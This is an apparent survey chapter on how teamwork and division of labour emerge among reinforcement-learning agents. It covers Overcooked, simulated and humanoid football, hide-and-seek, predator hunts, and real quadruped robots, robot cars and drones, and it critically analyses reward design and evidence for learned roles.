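Mao and Perrault used the same general training method in Overcooked, with some different settings. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, two cooks work in separate areas, but each can make and deliver soup alone. The trained pair delivered an average of 6.8 soups per match. One cook chose to load onions in about 69% of its decisions and also did every later stage of the work. The other chose to wait in 72% of its decisions. Neither passed any items to the other.

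This resembles the freeloading in Capture the Flag when two agents always trained together. The shared reward is again a likely explanation, because an agent that waits during a successful match gets the same positive score as the one that makes the soup.

But Mao and Perrault may overstate the case in describing the pair as one worker and one idler. The two cooks delivered 4 and 2 soups when each worked alone, and together they delivered more than 4, so the second cook may still have been useful. The share of choices also isn't the same as the share of time, because one decision to fetch an onion can cover several steps, while a cook who keeps waiting may decide much more often.

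The pair's total was also close to the sum of the two solo results, which fits two cooks working mostly separately, one faster than the other. Biswas and colleagues (2026), cited by Mao and Perrault, similarly found that agents in Overcooked can earn high rewards while depending very little on each other.

In the second kitchen, Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and serving window, so the cooks must pass items across a counter to deliver any soup. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per match. The layout breaks the symmetry between the cooks by giving them access to different equipment, and their jobs remain fixed as long as they stay on their own sides. Mao and Perrault don't report what happens if the cooks swap sides, so it is unclear whether each has learned one job or could do both.

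## What teamwork emerged among agents with simple simulated bodies?

Agents with simple simulated bodies have learned to pass a football, share the work of building a shelter and cut off fleeing prey. The footballers and builders seem to have taken on jobs according to the situation. The clearest sign of lasting roles comes from simulated predators that each had their own network and always trained with the same partners.

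### Football between spheres

Liu and colleagues built their 2019 football environment in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Each player is a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It has three continuous controls, one of which twists it around the vertical axis. A gentle twist steers the player, and a hard one swings its arms into the ball. An untrained player must first learn to kick the ball by spinning fast near it, and then learn how to spin so that the ball goes in a useful direction.

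At every step, a player receives 93 numbers, which include the positions and velocities of the ball, its teammate and both opponents, so unlike a Capture-the-Flag agent, it never has to search for its teammate. A match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds. When the ball leaves the pitch, the simulator throws it back in without penalising anyone, so a player loses little by kicking wildly.

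Players can also pass through each other, because Liu and colleagues switched off collisions between them to avoid needing rules for fouls. They found that matches became livelier as a result. But this removes part of football, since a defender can't block an attacker with its body, and two teammates who crowd the ball can't knock each other off course. Crowding still hurts the team, because it leaves nobody free to receive a pass or guard the goal.

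Each of the 32 players in the population had its own networks. Each match drew players at random regardless of skill, unlike in Capture the Flag, and players received no information about who the others were. But the reward a player can expect depends partly on the other players. For example, a chance to pass is worth more with a teammate who receives well. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a memory to the network that estimates future reward, so that its estimates could reflect how the other players had behaved so far, and this improved results. When the policy had a memory as well, players did worse against the main test teams but slightly better in a separate tournament.

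Population-based training worked much as in Capture the Flag, but a smaller skill gap was enough to trigger copying. A player copied another's network if its expected win rate against that player fell below 47%, an Elo gap of about 21 points. It also copied about half of the other player's settings, and each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by a fifth.

### Rewards that fade

A player earns a reward for a goal and a penalty for conceding one. The two shaping rewards, for the player's speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, provide more frequent feedback. The reward for moving towards the ball is never negative, so a player loses nothing by running away and could collect the reward repeatedly by running back and forth. With a large enough weight, this reward would teach players to do that instead of playing the game.

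Liu and colleagues' reward for the ball's speed depends on where the ball is going, not on who kicked it. A player therefore gains from a teammate's forward kick, which gives it some reason to leave the ball to a teammate in a better position. Neither shaping reward depends on where the teammate is.

Each of the four rewards has its own weight and its own discount factor:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_j \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_j^t\, r_{j,t}\right]$$

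Here r_{j,t} is reward *j* at step *t*, α_j is its weight and γ_j is its discount factor. Population-based training adjusted both the weights and the discount factors, so a player could plan far ahead for goals but only a second or so ahead for the chase.

To see why this matters for teamwork, suppose B is about to reach the ball. A can run towards it too, at 1 m/s for two seconds, or stay upfield, which raises the team's chance of scoring ten seconds later from 10% to 30%. Let the chase reward have a discount factor of 0.9 and a goal be worth 1. With these invented numbers, A's gains are as follows:

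| Weight of chase reward | Discount factor for goals | Gain from chasing | Gain from staying upfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the first row, A should chase. Either a longer view of goals or a smaller chase reward is enough to change that.

In the experiment, the relative weight of the chase reward fell quickly and its discount factor also fell, while the discount factors for goals and for the ball's speed towards goal rose. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero early in training and grew again towards the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as players learning to score first and defend later.

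As in Capture the Flag, a setting can spread because the player that has it is good for other reasons. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three random seeds to look for recurring trends, but they mention consistent trends only for two technical settings of the learning algorithm, so it is unclear whether the chase reward faded each time.

### From chasing to passing

With the shaping rewards, players soon beat an opponent that moved at random. They first learned to run at the ball as fast as they could, and because both teammates did so, they spent less time apart. Later they ran at the ball less and spread out again. Overall, passes were about as common at the end as at the beginning, but passes of more than 10 m increased until they became as common as interceptions over the same distance.

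Equal numbers mean that opponents won half of these long balls, which is less than they would win by chance. A player has two opponents and only one teammate, so if a long kick were equally likely to reach any of the other three players, interceptions would outnumber passes two to one.

Liu and colleagues also describe a recurring move in their recordings, in which one player crossed the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre. The teammate often changed direction before the pass, apparently in anticipation. The two players briefly had different, complementary jobs, but these roles seem to depend on the situation, since any player could end up on the wing or in the centre. They didn't count how often the move happened.

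Spreading out is weak evidence of teamwork on its own, because players would crowd the ball less once the chase reward fades even if they ignored each other. The counterfactual policy divergence helps because it measures whether a player would act differently if its teammate were somewhere else.

The ball's position influenced a player's actions most throughout training, and its influence peaked early. The other players' positions had a small, steady influence for the first 5 billion training steps, which then grew around when players began to spread out. Moving the teammate changed a player's actions more than moving either opponent did, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. The opponents' influence grew later. Liu and colleagues conclude that players learned to use a teammate before they learned to deal with opponents.

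This comparison is between influences at the same stage of training, so growing precision can't explain the result. But it doesn't show whether players used the information to cooperate.

### One player at two ages

The probe task directly tests passing by placing two opponents in the middle and a teammate on the left or right. Liu and colleagues tested one agent at two points in its training, using 100 short games for each arrangement.

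| Training so far | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | right | 56 | 27 |

Across both sides, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. The early agent always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. Its 31 passes may have been accidents, since it usually lost the ball to the right, where its teammate was sometimes standing. The later agent passed to both sides.

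Passes and interceptions add up to 121 in the second row, so a single game can contain more than one event, and the counts aren't success rates. In one recorded game from the third row, the player passed to its teammate and immediately got the ball back, which counts as two passes. The number of games with at least one pass could therefore be well below 76.

The table also covers only one agent, and it doesn't separate passing from receiving. If the teammate was also more experienced in the later games, its better running could explain part of the improvement. Pairing the later passer with the earlier receiver, and the earlier passer with the later receiver, would show how much each contributed.

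### Who counts as the better team?

Liu and colleagues needed opponents of known quality to compare versions of their players. They ran a million matches between ten teams from earlier training runs and found the circular results among teams A, B and C described above.

They dealt with this through *Nash averaging*, which is based on a game where two people each secretly pick a team and the two teams play. It finds how often each person should pick each team so that the other can't gain an advantage. These frequencies are then used to weight a new team's results against the field.

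For example, suppose A beats B by an average of 0.1 goals, B beats C by 0.3 and C beats A by 0.2. The weights are then 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C, and none of the three can beat this mixture on average. Adding copies of C to the field would not increase C's total weight, so a team can't rate highly just because the field contains many opponents it beats. In the football study, only three of the ten teams received any weight.

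The choice of opponents affected which training method looked best. Players with a separate discount factor for each reward and memory in both networks came first in a tournament between the newly trained populations. Against the three weighted teams, they learned faster than similar players without separate discount factors but ended up weaker. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that each population was less varied than the test teams. Playing with 31 partners and opponents doesn't prepare a player for every style if those 31 have learned from each other.

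The recordings show that the three teams play differently, but the study doesn't identify what makes A strong against B and weak against C. The cause could be teamwork, such as how far teammates spread out, or something simpler, such as how hard they kick.

### The same game without a population

A much smaller experiment suggests that agents can learn to pass without a large population. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021) used the same football environment with jumping switched off. An agent first learned to score on an empty pitch. New agents then learned to beat it one against one, and finally a team of two learned to beat two of those agents.

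Each player had its own networks and its own record of past experience, but in the later stages players also learned from their opponents' recorded experience. This makes the players less independent than those in the 2019 study, although it speeds up learning because a beginner can learn from the results of a competent player's actions.

The trained teams passed more often than their opponents, which isn't surprising, because the opponents had learned to play alone and could not observe their teammates. Other results differed from those of the earlier study. Speed towards the ball rose, fell sharply and then climbed steadily for the rest of training. The version that passed more also ran at the ball faster, and teams that spread out more did not pass more.

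The rewards may explain the difference. Samtani and colleagues rewarded players for getting closer to the ball, penalized them for moving away, and did not reduce this reward over time. Their players may have learned to pass while staying near the ball because the incentive to approach it never faded. The result shows that spreading out and passing don't have to develop together, so researchers measuring teamwork can't use one as a proxy for the other. Samtani and colleagues describe their players' coordination as less explicit than in the 2019 study.

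They also report needing under 40 million interactions with the game, about a thousandth of the number in the earlier work. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because Liu and colleagues count the steps that a player's learning algorithm processed, including repeats, and note that far fewer steps were actually played. The same applies to the 5 and 80 billion steps in the probe task.

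### Building and locking in hide-and-seek

Football teammates coordinate mostly through the ball, but teammates in hide-and-seek can also rearrange their surroundings. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with walls, ramps and boxes. A physics engine determines how the agents' bodies and the objects move, but control is discrete because agents choose their forces from a finite list. They can also grab objects and lock them in place.

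According to OpenAI's project summary, *Emergent tool use*, the hiders each receive +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. A hider therefore gains nothing from hiding well if a seeker can see its teammate. The seekers receive the opposite rewards. Each game begins with a preparation phase in which seekers can't move and no agent earns a reward.

Nobody rewarded the agents for touching objects. They learned to use them because each team's new strategy gave the other a problem to solve.

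| Phase | New strategy | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | from the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb over the walls with ramps | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps out of the way first | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter | about 380 million |
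| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | later still |

The fifth strategy surprised the researchers. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter. They could do this because an agent can move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it holds on to the box it is standing on, the box moves too.

The preparation phase is short, which gives hiders a reason to share the work. They learned to fetch separate boxes and bring them to where they were building.

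Comparing how long teams of different sizes take to secure the same number of boxes would help show how much hiders gain from sharing the work. Counting locked boxes would be a poor measure because the number of boxes is limited and a lone hider may already lock most of them.

Fetching separate boxes is a borderline case of division of labour, since the hiders do the same job on different objects, like the generalist cooks who each make whole soups. The hiders also learned to pass boxes to teammates, which is a better example because one hider supplies the box and the other puts it in place, and neither job is useful without the other.

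The hide-and-seek agents did not learn fully independently. They all ran copies of one policy, and during training, the network that estimated each agent's future reward received information about the whole scene, including objects and other agents hidden from that agent. During play, each agent used only its own observations and memory.

Baker and colleagues tested both kinds of sharing. Agents with separate policies still reached all six phases, although they needed more training. Agents whose reward estimates relied only on what they could see never got beyond the third phase. This suggests that the extra information mattered more than the shared policy. But OpenAI reports that, even with the extra information, training also failed to reach the fourth phase when each network update used too little data. The agents with restricted estimates may therefore have just needed more training to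 progress, and a longer run could test this.

### Chasers and blockers

Independent learners can also take on complementary roles without any such help. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey that was learning to escape. The predators and prey are disks in a flat, square arena. Ten times a second, each one accelerates in one of 12 directions or does nothing, and drag slows it down. A predator can't stop or turn instantly, but its actions are discrete.

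Each predator had its own network and learned only from its own rewards. It observed the positions and velocities of all the others, and it earned +1 for a catch and −1 for leaving the arena. Tsutsui and colleagues varied the number of predators, their acceleration relative to the prey's, and whether a catch rewarded only the successful predator or all of them.

The benefit of teamwork depended on how quickly the predators accelerated relative to the prey. Predators that accelerated as fast as the prey, or 20% faster, caught it in about 99% of hunts even when alone, so a partner could add almost nothing. Predators that accelerated 20% more slowly than the prey rarely caught it alone, and each additional predator helped considerably.

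More predators would catch more prey even if they ignored each other. To allow for this, Tsutsui and colleagues calculated the success rate expected from *n* predators hunting separately:

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - P_1)^n$$

If a lone predator's success rate, P_1, is 20%, the formula predicts 36% for two predators and 49% for three. The slow predators did much better than predicted in every condition except the one where two predators hunted together and only the one that made the catch received a reward.

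Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each agent spent its time and compared the predators' maps with the prey's. When two predators did not share rewards, both maps closely resembled the prey's, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78, because both predators followed it. When they shared rewards, the correlation was 0.65 for one predator and about zero for the other. The first still chased the prey, while the second stayed in a few places and blocked its escape.

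A blocker often enables its partner to make the catch. If only the catcher receives a reward, blocking is a poor choice for the individual, even when it is best for the pair. Sharing the reward removes this conflict.

With three predators, however, sharing the reward made little difference to the success rate. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the arena was so small that predators chasing for themselves could still trap the prey against its edge or in the path of another predator. The shared-reward team had a clearer blocker than the other team, but the two did about equally well, so division of labour was not the only way to win here.

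### When sharing rewards backfires

Zhao, Tang and colleagues found in *Sharing is Not Needed* that sharing rewards can make a hunt worse. In their version, predators received a penalty for the force they used, and each bite had a one-in-five chance of killing the prey. After a kill, the reward went either to all predators equally or, to a varying degree, to those closest to the prey.

Predators that kept most of the reward for themselves killed more prey than those that shared it equally. They also killed more as their group grew, while groups that shared equally did no better, or even worse, with extra members. When moving took a lot of energy, predators that shared equally hardly moved, because each could save its energy and still collect its share if another made the kill. Permanent Capture-the-Flag pairs showed the same freeloading, but here it was more attractive because it also saved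 energy.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. In the experiment by Tsutsui and colleagues, moving carried no penalty, so a predator had nothing to gain by standing idle. Zhao and colleagues used centralised training, in which the algorithm judged each predator's actions with information from all of them, and they counted kills without measuring roles. Sharing rewards benefits a predator that blocks, but also one that does nothing. Which effect is larger depends partly on the penalty for moving.

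That can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also switched predators that had learned to hunt for individual rewards to shared rewards and kept training them. The predators got worse even when moving carried no penalty. Another likely cause is that a shared reward makes it harder for a predator to tell whether its own actions contributed to a kill.

### Lasting roles, or one lucky split?

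The predators that shared rewards came closer to fixed roles than the footballers or the hiders did. All animals started each hunt at random positions, yet the same predator usually did the blocking, so the difference between the predators must lie largely in their networks. Tsutsui and colleagues add that the predators could swap roles when the situation required it, so the roles were lasting preferences rather than rigid assignments.

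The two predators could develop such preferences because they had separate networks and trained with the same partner in every hunt. One could safely become a blocker, since the other would always chase. In the 2019 football study, a player with such a preference would sometimes have had a teammate with the same one.

It is hard to say how reliably these roles appear. Tsutsui and colleagues tested their predators on ten sets of 100 hunts, but the sets differed only in where the animals started. The small variation between sets is therefore little evidence of how a newly trained pair would behave, and such a pair might divide the work differently or not at all.

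The predators also coped with unfamiliar prey. Ten people used joysticks to control the prey against the slow predators, and larger groups of predators again caught it more often. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, for example by staying in one place, but groups rarely did. The predators kept their usual teammates in this test, though, and a better test of a blocker would be to pair it with a new partner, especially another blocker.

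### Does an elaborate hunt need an elaborate mind?

Tsutsui and colleagues argue that complementary roles in hunting, such as those of chimpanzees and lions, don't necessarily require *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know or intend. Biologists have often taken such roles as a sign of advanced cognition, but the simulated predators in this study learned by trial and error which actions to take in which situations, and nothing in their design represents another animal's thoughts.

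In pairs of predators that shared rewards, situations with similar distances between the predators and the prey produced similar activity in the predators' networks. A predator's network did not receive its partner's distance from the prey as an input, so it must have derived that distance from other information.

The paper's reviewers objected that a network can contain a model of other agents even if nobody built one in. Tsutsui and colleagues agreed that this is difficult to rule out. Their first version had said that the predators needed neither shared intentions nor a model of their partners' abilities. The published version claims only that the predators had no explicit mechanism comparable to aspects of theory of mind. It also calls the link between distances and decisions an association, because the researchers had not altered the network's activity to see whether behaviour changed.

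The study's best evidence comes from predators controlled by a few hand-written rules, which depend mainly on distances. A predator first checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey. One predator can then chase, take a shortcut or approach, while the other can chase or wait in ambush. These predators hunted much like the trained ones. Their rules are easier to interpret than a trained network, and reading them confirms that they contain no model of a partner's mind.

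This shows that simple rules can be enough to carry out such a hunt, but not that the trained networks follow the same rules or that such rules are easy to find. The trained predators had needed a million practice hunts, and the researchers wrote the program after watching them and took its ambush points from them.

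## Does team play still emerge with humanoid bodies and real robots?

Simulated humanoids learn to share the work in a football match, but only after long practice at moving and kicking. On real robots, learned teamwork was still small-scale in late 2026. Two four-legged robots had learned to pass to each other, and robot cars had learned to obstruct a rival team's building work. Two teams of 11 humanoid robots played each other for the first time in July 2026, but the winning team's tactics were programmed by hand.

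### Three stages of training

The humanoid study, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, keeps the two-a-side format of the 2019 football study but replaces the spheres with jointed bodies 1.5 m tall. These players can collide with each other, and the ball bounces off the edges of the pitch. An untrained player moving its 56 joints at random would twitch and fall over, and would almost never kick the ball, let alone complete a pass, so Liu and colleagues trained their players in three stages.

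| Stage | What the player practises | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitating recorded human movements | none |
| 2 | Four football drills | none |
| 3 | Full matches | one teammate and two opponents |

The first stage used about an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture, which records how a person moves. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 1,245 snippets of four to eight seconds and trained a separate policy to imitate each one. They then compressed these policies into a single network, the *motor module*. It takes in the current state of the body and 60 numbers that describe the movement wanted over the next moments, and it outputs the 56 joint positions. The module then stayed fixed while the player learned to choose the 60 numbers.

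Choosing 60 numbers instead of 56 makes trial and error more productive, despite the extra numbers, because random choices now tend to produce human-like movements. The recordings came from scripted football scenes, but Liu and colleagues treated each person's movements separately and had no ball data, so the module had no examples of teamwork to copy.

In the second stage, players practised four drills alone:

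- *Follow*: stay close to a moving target.
- *Dribble*: keep the ball close to a moving target.
- *Shoot*: score with at most three touches.
- *Kick-to-target*: send the ball to a distant fixed point within a few seconds.

Liu and colleagues trained a population of players for each drill and picked the best player. They then trained another network, called a *drill prior*, to imitate that player without seeing the target. The prior for kick-to-target therefore captures how to kick a ball a long way but not where to send it.

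In the third stage, the player learns from matches but pays a penalty for moving in ways that resemble none of the drills. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\bar{J} = J - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi \,\Big\|\, \sum_{i=1}^{4} \beta_i \mu_i\Big)\right]$$

Here J is the expected reward, π is the player's policy, μ_i is the prior for drill *i*, β_i is that drill's weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The four weights add up to 1.

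The penalty compares the player with a mixture of the drills, so it can stay small as long as the player behaves like any one of them:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \sum_i \beta_i \mu_i\Big) \le \min_i \big(D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \mu_i) - \log_2 \beta_i\big)$$

Suppose each of the four drills has a weight of 1/4, and a player about to score moves exactly like the shooting prior. Its divergence from the mixture is at most −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, even if its movements are nothing like following a target. If the penalty were the average of four separate divergences, it would be 15 bits for a player that differed from each of the other three drills by 20 bits. The mixture lets a player switch between skills as the match requires.

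Trained players do switch in this way. Over an hour of play, their movements were closest on average to the *follow* prior, but when they prepared to kick, their movements became less like it and more like the three priors that involve the ball.

For each match, the system drew two members at random from a population of 16 and formed each team from two copies of one member. The copies observe no player number, so their roles must depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations, each for 80 billion steps, which took about six weeks.

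### First crowding, then passing

Training had two phases. During the first 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps, players learned to run, get up and win the ball. After six hours, they could recover from 80% of their falls. The division-of-labour score fell during this phase because both teammates chased the ball. It then rose, eventually passing 0.85.

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
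|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | falling | above 0.85 |
| Share of touches that are passes of at least 5 m | low | 6% |
| Share of those passes that travel over 10 m | below 20% | about 40% |
| Ball's influence compared with the teammate's | 40 times as large | less than 5 times |
| Ball's influence compared with either opponent's | 700 times as large | about 10 times |
| Probe score for kicking towards the teammate's side | below 50% | 60% |
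| Correlation between expected reward and the ball heading for the teammate's side | negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |

When crowding declined and the division-of-labour score rose, at least one teammate was still close to the ball most of the time, so the rise wasn't caused by players avoiding the ball. It is harder to rule out that the other teammate was idle, but the off-ball player's scoring opportunities increased, which would be unlikely if it were standing still. In one recorded move, a player turned to run upfield before its teammate kicked the ball, then received the pass.

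The influence figures show that players became more responsive to opponents as well as to teammates. Early on, the teammate influenced a player's actions about 17 times as much as either opponent did (700/40), but by the end only about twice as much. In the 2019 study, too, the teammate's influence grew before the opponents' did.

The probe score of 60% is modestly above the 50% that a passer would average if it ignored its teammate. Neutral games, such as those with a backward kick, count as half a point and so pull the score towards 50%. If half the games were neutral, a passer scoring 60% overall would have chosen the correct side in 70% of the others. We would need the share of neutral games to judge the passer's choices when it managed to kick forwards.

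A score below 50% early in training means that the passer tended to kick away from its teammate. Liu and colleagues suggest that players who all chased the ball may have been trying not to obstruct each other. The early players may therefore have responded to their teammates, but in a way that made passing less likely.

Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read facts about the game from a player's memory. It was easier to tell which teammate was closest to the ball from the memory than from the player's raw observations. This helps in deciding who should chase the ball. But whether the teammate had fallen over was harder to read from the memory than from the observations.

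That gap is surprising, because a player whose teammate is on the ground may need to defend alone. It may matter little if players get up quickly. Researchers could test this by knocking a player over during a match and checking whether its teammate changes position.

### What happened without the drills?

Liu and colleagues compared four versions of the training, with three populations for each, to find out which parts mattered. All four versions used the motor module.

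| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and basic shaping rewards | Best performance, similar in all three populations |
| Drills, but rewards only for goals | Players scored but moved slowly and couldn't get up after falling |
| Basic shaping rewards, but no drills | Players in two populations rolled across the pitch; in the third, they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| Drills, basic shaping rewards and extra rewards for coordination | Good performance, but usually worse than the first version |

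Rolling is easier to learn than running and still earns a reward for moving towards the ball. Once players have learned to roll, small changes to their movements won't turn the roll into a run, so they stay stuck with a poor technique. The motor module was based on recordings of human movement, but it didn't prevent this because some recordings showed goalkeepers diving and players sliding along the ground.

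The last version added rewards for kicking the ball towards a teammate and for spreading out to control more of the pitch. With these rewards, most of the behaviour statistics stayed the same, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. Rewarding every kick towards a teammate gives players a reason to pass when they should shoot.

Liu and colleagues' second explanation is that a population of 16 may be too small to find good values for so many reward weights. They added both rewards at once and didn't try a larger population, so it isn't clear which explanation matters more. These two rewards didn't help, but a better-designed reward for coordination still might.

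### Why did the humanoids start to cooperate?

Liu and colleagues attribute the teamwork to competitive pressure. The standard version had no reward for passing or for moving into a good position, yet players improved at both as they trained against stronger opponents. In their view, once the earlier stages have taught players to move well enough to benefit from cooperating, they learn to do so because it helps them win.

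This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate competition as the cause, because all four versions trained against opponents from a population that was also improving. Players might learn to pass against any opponent that leaves a teammate free. Training a team against fixed opponents would show whether teamwork needs improving opponents.

The reward for chasing the ball, which only the closest teammate could earn, may also have helped teammates learn to spread out. For most of a passage of play that Liu and colleagues analysed, this reward contributed more than goals did to a trained player's estimate of future reward. Restricting the reward to one player is not necessary, because teammates in the 2019 study could both earn it at once and still learned to spread out as it faded. But the restriction may have made spreading out easier to learn with a humanoid body.

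Both the humanoids and the much simpler players of 2019 crowded the ball at first. This makes learning to walk a less likely reason than the timing of rewards, since chasing the ball brings rewards quickly, while a good position is rewarded only if a teammate can deliver the ball. Starting matches with humanoids that already run and kick well would help test this explanation, since the crowding phase should then be shorter.

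The three populations trained with the standard version reached similar skill, so the method seems fairly reliable, but the behaviour statistics come from only one of them.

The simulated players also had advantages that robots lack. They received the exact positions of the ball and goals, and they never grew tired. Liu and colleagues wrote that their results weren't suitable for direct transfer to real robots.

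### Four-legged robots that pass

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved learned team football from simulation to real robots in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*. Two attackers played against one defender on a 10 m by 8 m pitch, all of them Unitree Go1 robots about the size of a dog. Earlier learned football between real legged robots had mostly been one against one.

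The robots first learned to walk, dribble and kick as separate skills. A second policy then learned to choose, five times per second, either to stop or to use one of these skills in one of eight directions, which gives it 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 options. Its tactical decisions are therefore discrete, although the chosen skill controls the joints of a complex body continuously.

With this separation, the two-level system won 98.3% of simulated games against an opponent that stood still, while a single policy that controlled the joints directly won 37.5%. The robots also had a skill for stopping an incoming ball at first, but they gave it up during training because turning to stop the ball and then turning back was slower than dribbling or kicking it while it moved.

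The attackers and the defender took turns training, each against a collection of the other side's earlier policies. In simulation, the attackers eventually learned to wait with the ball until the defender came closer and then pass to a teammate who had already moved forwards. In a later version, the two attackers briefly did different jobs. One blocked the defender's path, which let the other bring the ball past and pass to the blocker.

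These robots are less independent than the simulated humanoids. Teammates share one policy and training is centralised, although each robot makes its own decisions during a match. They send each other their positions by radio but don't exchange plans.

Su and colleagues say they gave no explicit reward for coordination, but some of their rewards encouraged teammates to keep apart. A robot was rewarded for approaching the ball only if it was closer to the ball than its teammate was, and it was penalised for getting too close to any other robot. A hand-written rule also stopped robots from walking into each other. Passing and luring the defender are therefore better evidence of emergent teamwork than spacing.

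The starting positions may also have helped to create the roles. Each game began with the ball near one particular attacker. In 1,000 simulated games against a defender that always walked towards the ball, the attackers won 89.2% from their usual starting areas. They won 81.9% when the defender started from a larger area, but only 68.9% when the attackers did. They could still play from unfamiliar positions, but their strategy depended partly on where each one started.

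On the real pitch, the two attackers passed and scored against the ball-chasing defender. In another game, a trained defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked. One robot, which had trained only with a copy of itself, passed to a human teammate, who scored.

These examples show that learned passing can work on real robots without further training. But Su and colleagues don't report how often it worked, and a defender that always runs at the ball is easy to beat with a pass. Switching off the second attacker in half of a series of real matches would show how much it contributes. Su and colleagues expect larger teams to be difficult, partly because robots would often block each other's view of the ball.

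### Robot cars and the problem of timing

Wheeled robots have shown learned team tactics in a different contest. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained two teams of robot cars to build a two-storey structure from blocks and folding ramps, with only enough material for one team to finish. Teammates shared one policy, and a central network evaluated their actions during training. Each car chose from 11 discrete actions, such as moving forwards or lifting a block.

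Some cars learned to drive into the other team's area and raise a block there, which stopped the opponents from completing their structure. Zhao and colleagues saw this blocking in simulation and on the real robots. In another example, a car took a block from the opponents' structure and used it to finish its own team's. A team would be dividing labour if one car obstructed opponents while its teammates built, but Zhao and colleagues give only examples and don't measure how often teammates split the work this way.

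The cars also had a problem specific to teams. In the fast simulation used for training, all cars finish their actions at the same time. In reality, turning takes longer than driving straight, so one car may still be moving when its teammate is ready for the next step. A plan that depends on both being in place can then fail even if each car does its part correctly.

Zhao and colleagues measured this problem in a second, slower simulation with realistic timing. They tried two remedies: making cars stop at random during training, and starting some training games from situations recorded in the slower simulation. The table gives the share of successful games in the training simulation and the number of successes out of 30 in the slower one.

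| Training method | Building together, training simulation | Building together, realistic timing | Competition, training simulation | Competition, realistic timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97% | 14 of 30 | 73% | 13 of 30 |
| Random stops | 90% | 15 of 30 | 73% | 14 of 30 |
| Recorded starting situations | 98% | 20 of 30 | 76% | 16 of 30 |
| Both | 99% | 23 of 30 | 72% | 20 of 30 |

The drop from 97% to 47% (14 out of 30 games) shows that a learned plan can become much less reliable when its timing changes. Using both remedies recovered much of the loss, but each figure comes from only 30 games, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

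The competition results are harder to interpret because a game counts as a success if either team finishes building. If both teams became very good at blocking, the success rate would fall.

### Drone volleyball and robot boats

Volleyball seems well suited to studying division of labour, since one player usually receives the ball, another sets it up and a third attacks. *VolleyBots* (2025) introduced a simulated version for two teams of three drones with rackets. A team that followed hand-written rules won 69.5% of 1,000 games against a team trained by ordinary self-play. The rules assigned each drone a ready-made skill, such as passing or attacking, after each hit, while the self-play team had to learn both flying and tactics from scratch.

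Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, kept separate skills but let a network learn when to use them. The drones first learned seven skills, then the network learned through self-play which skill to give each drone, and finally the skills and the strategy were trained together. The resulting team won 71% of its games against the hand-written one.

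The last training step changed how the team played. Zhang and colleagues report that drones switched between passing and attacking, and in one rally the drone that normally sets up an attack sent the ball straight over the net instead. The version trained in all three steps won 71.5% of its games against the version trained in only the first two.

However, these roles didn't emerge among independent learners. A single network observes all six drones and controls the three on its team, so no drone has to predict its teammates' actions. The researchers also defined the main jobs in advance by choosing skills such as "set" and "attack". The network learned how to assign these jobs, and joint training then changed how the drones carried them out.

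Robot boats would allow a closer comparison with the Capture-the-Flag agents. Aquaticus is a Capture-the-Flag competition on water, and Pyquaticus is a simple simulator for training agents to play it. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes several policies trained in Pyquaticus and explains that the simulator makes it easier to move learned policies onto the Aquaticus system.

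In the basic reward scheme, a boat earns 50 points for grabbing the flag, 100 for bringing it home, and 100 for tagging an opponent who has entered its side without the flag. A boat can therefore earn as many points by guarding its own side as by capturing a flag. If boats trained with these rewards divide into attackers and defenders, part of the reason may be that both jobs earn points directly. Even if moving from simulator to boat becomes easier, it would take results from matches on the water to show that learned teamwork survives the move.

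### Humanoid robots in 2026

Neither of the two best-known humanoid football demonstrations of 2026 showed whether humanoids can learn teamwork. In one, the players had learned to play but had no teammates, while the other used full teams with programmed tactics.

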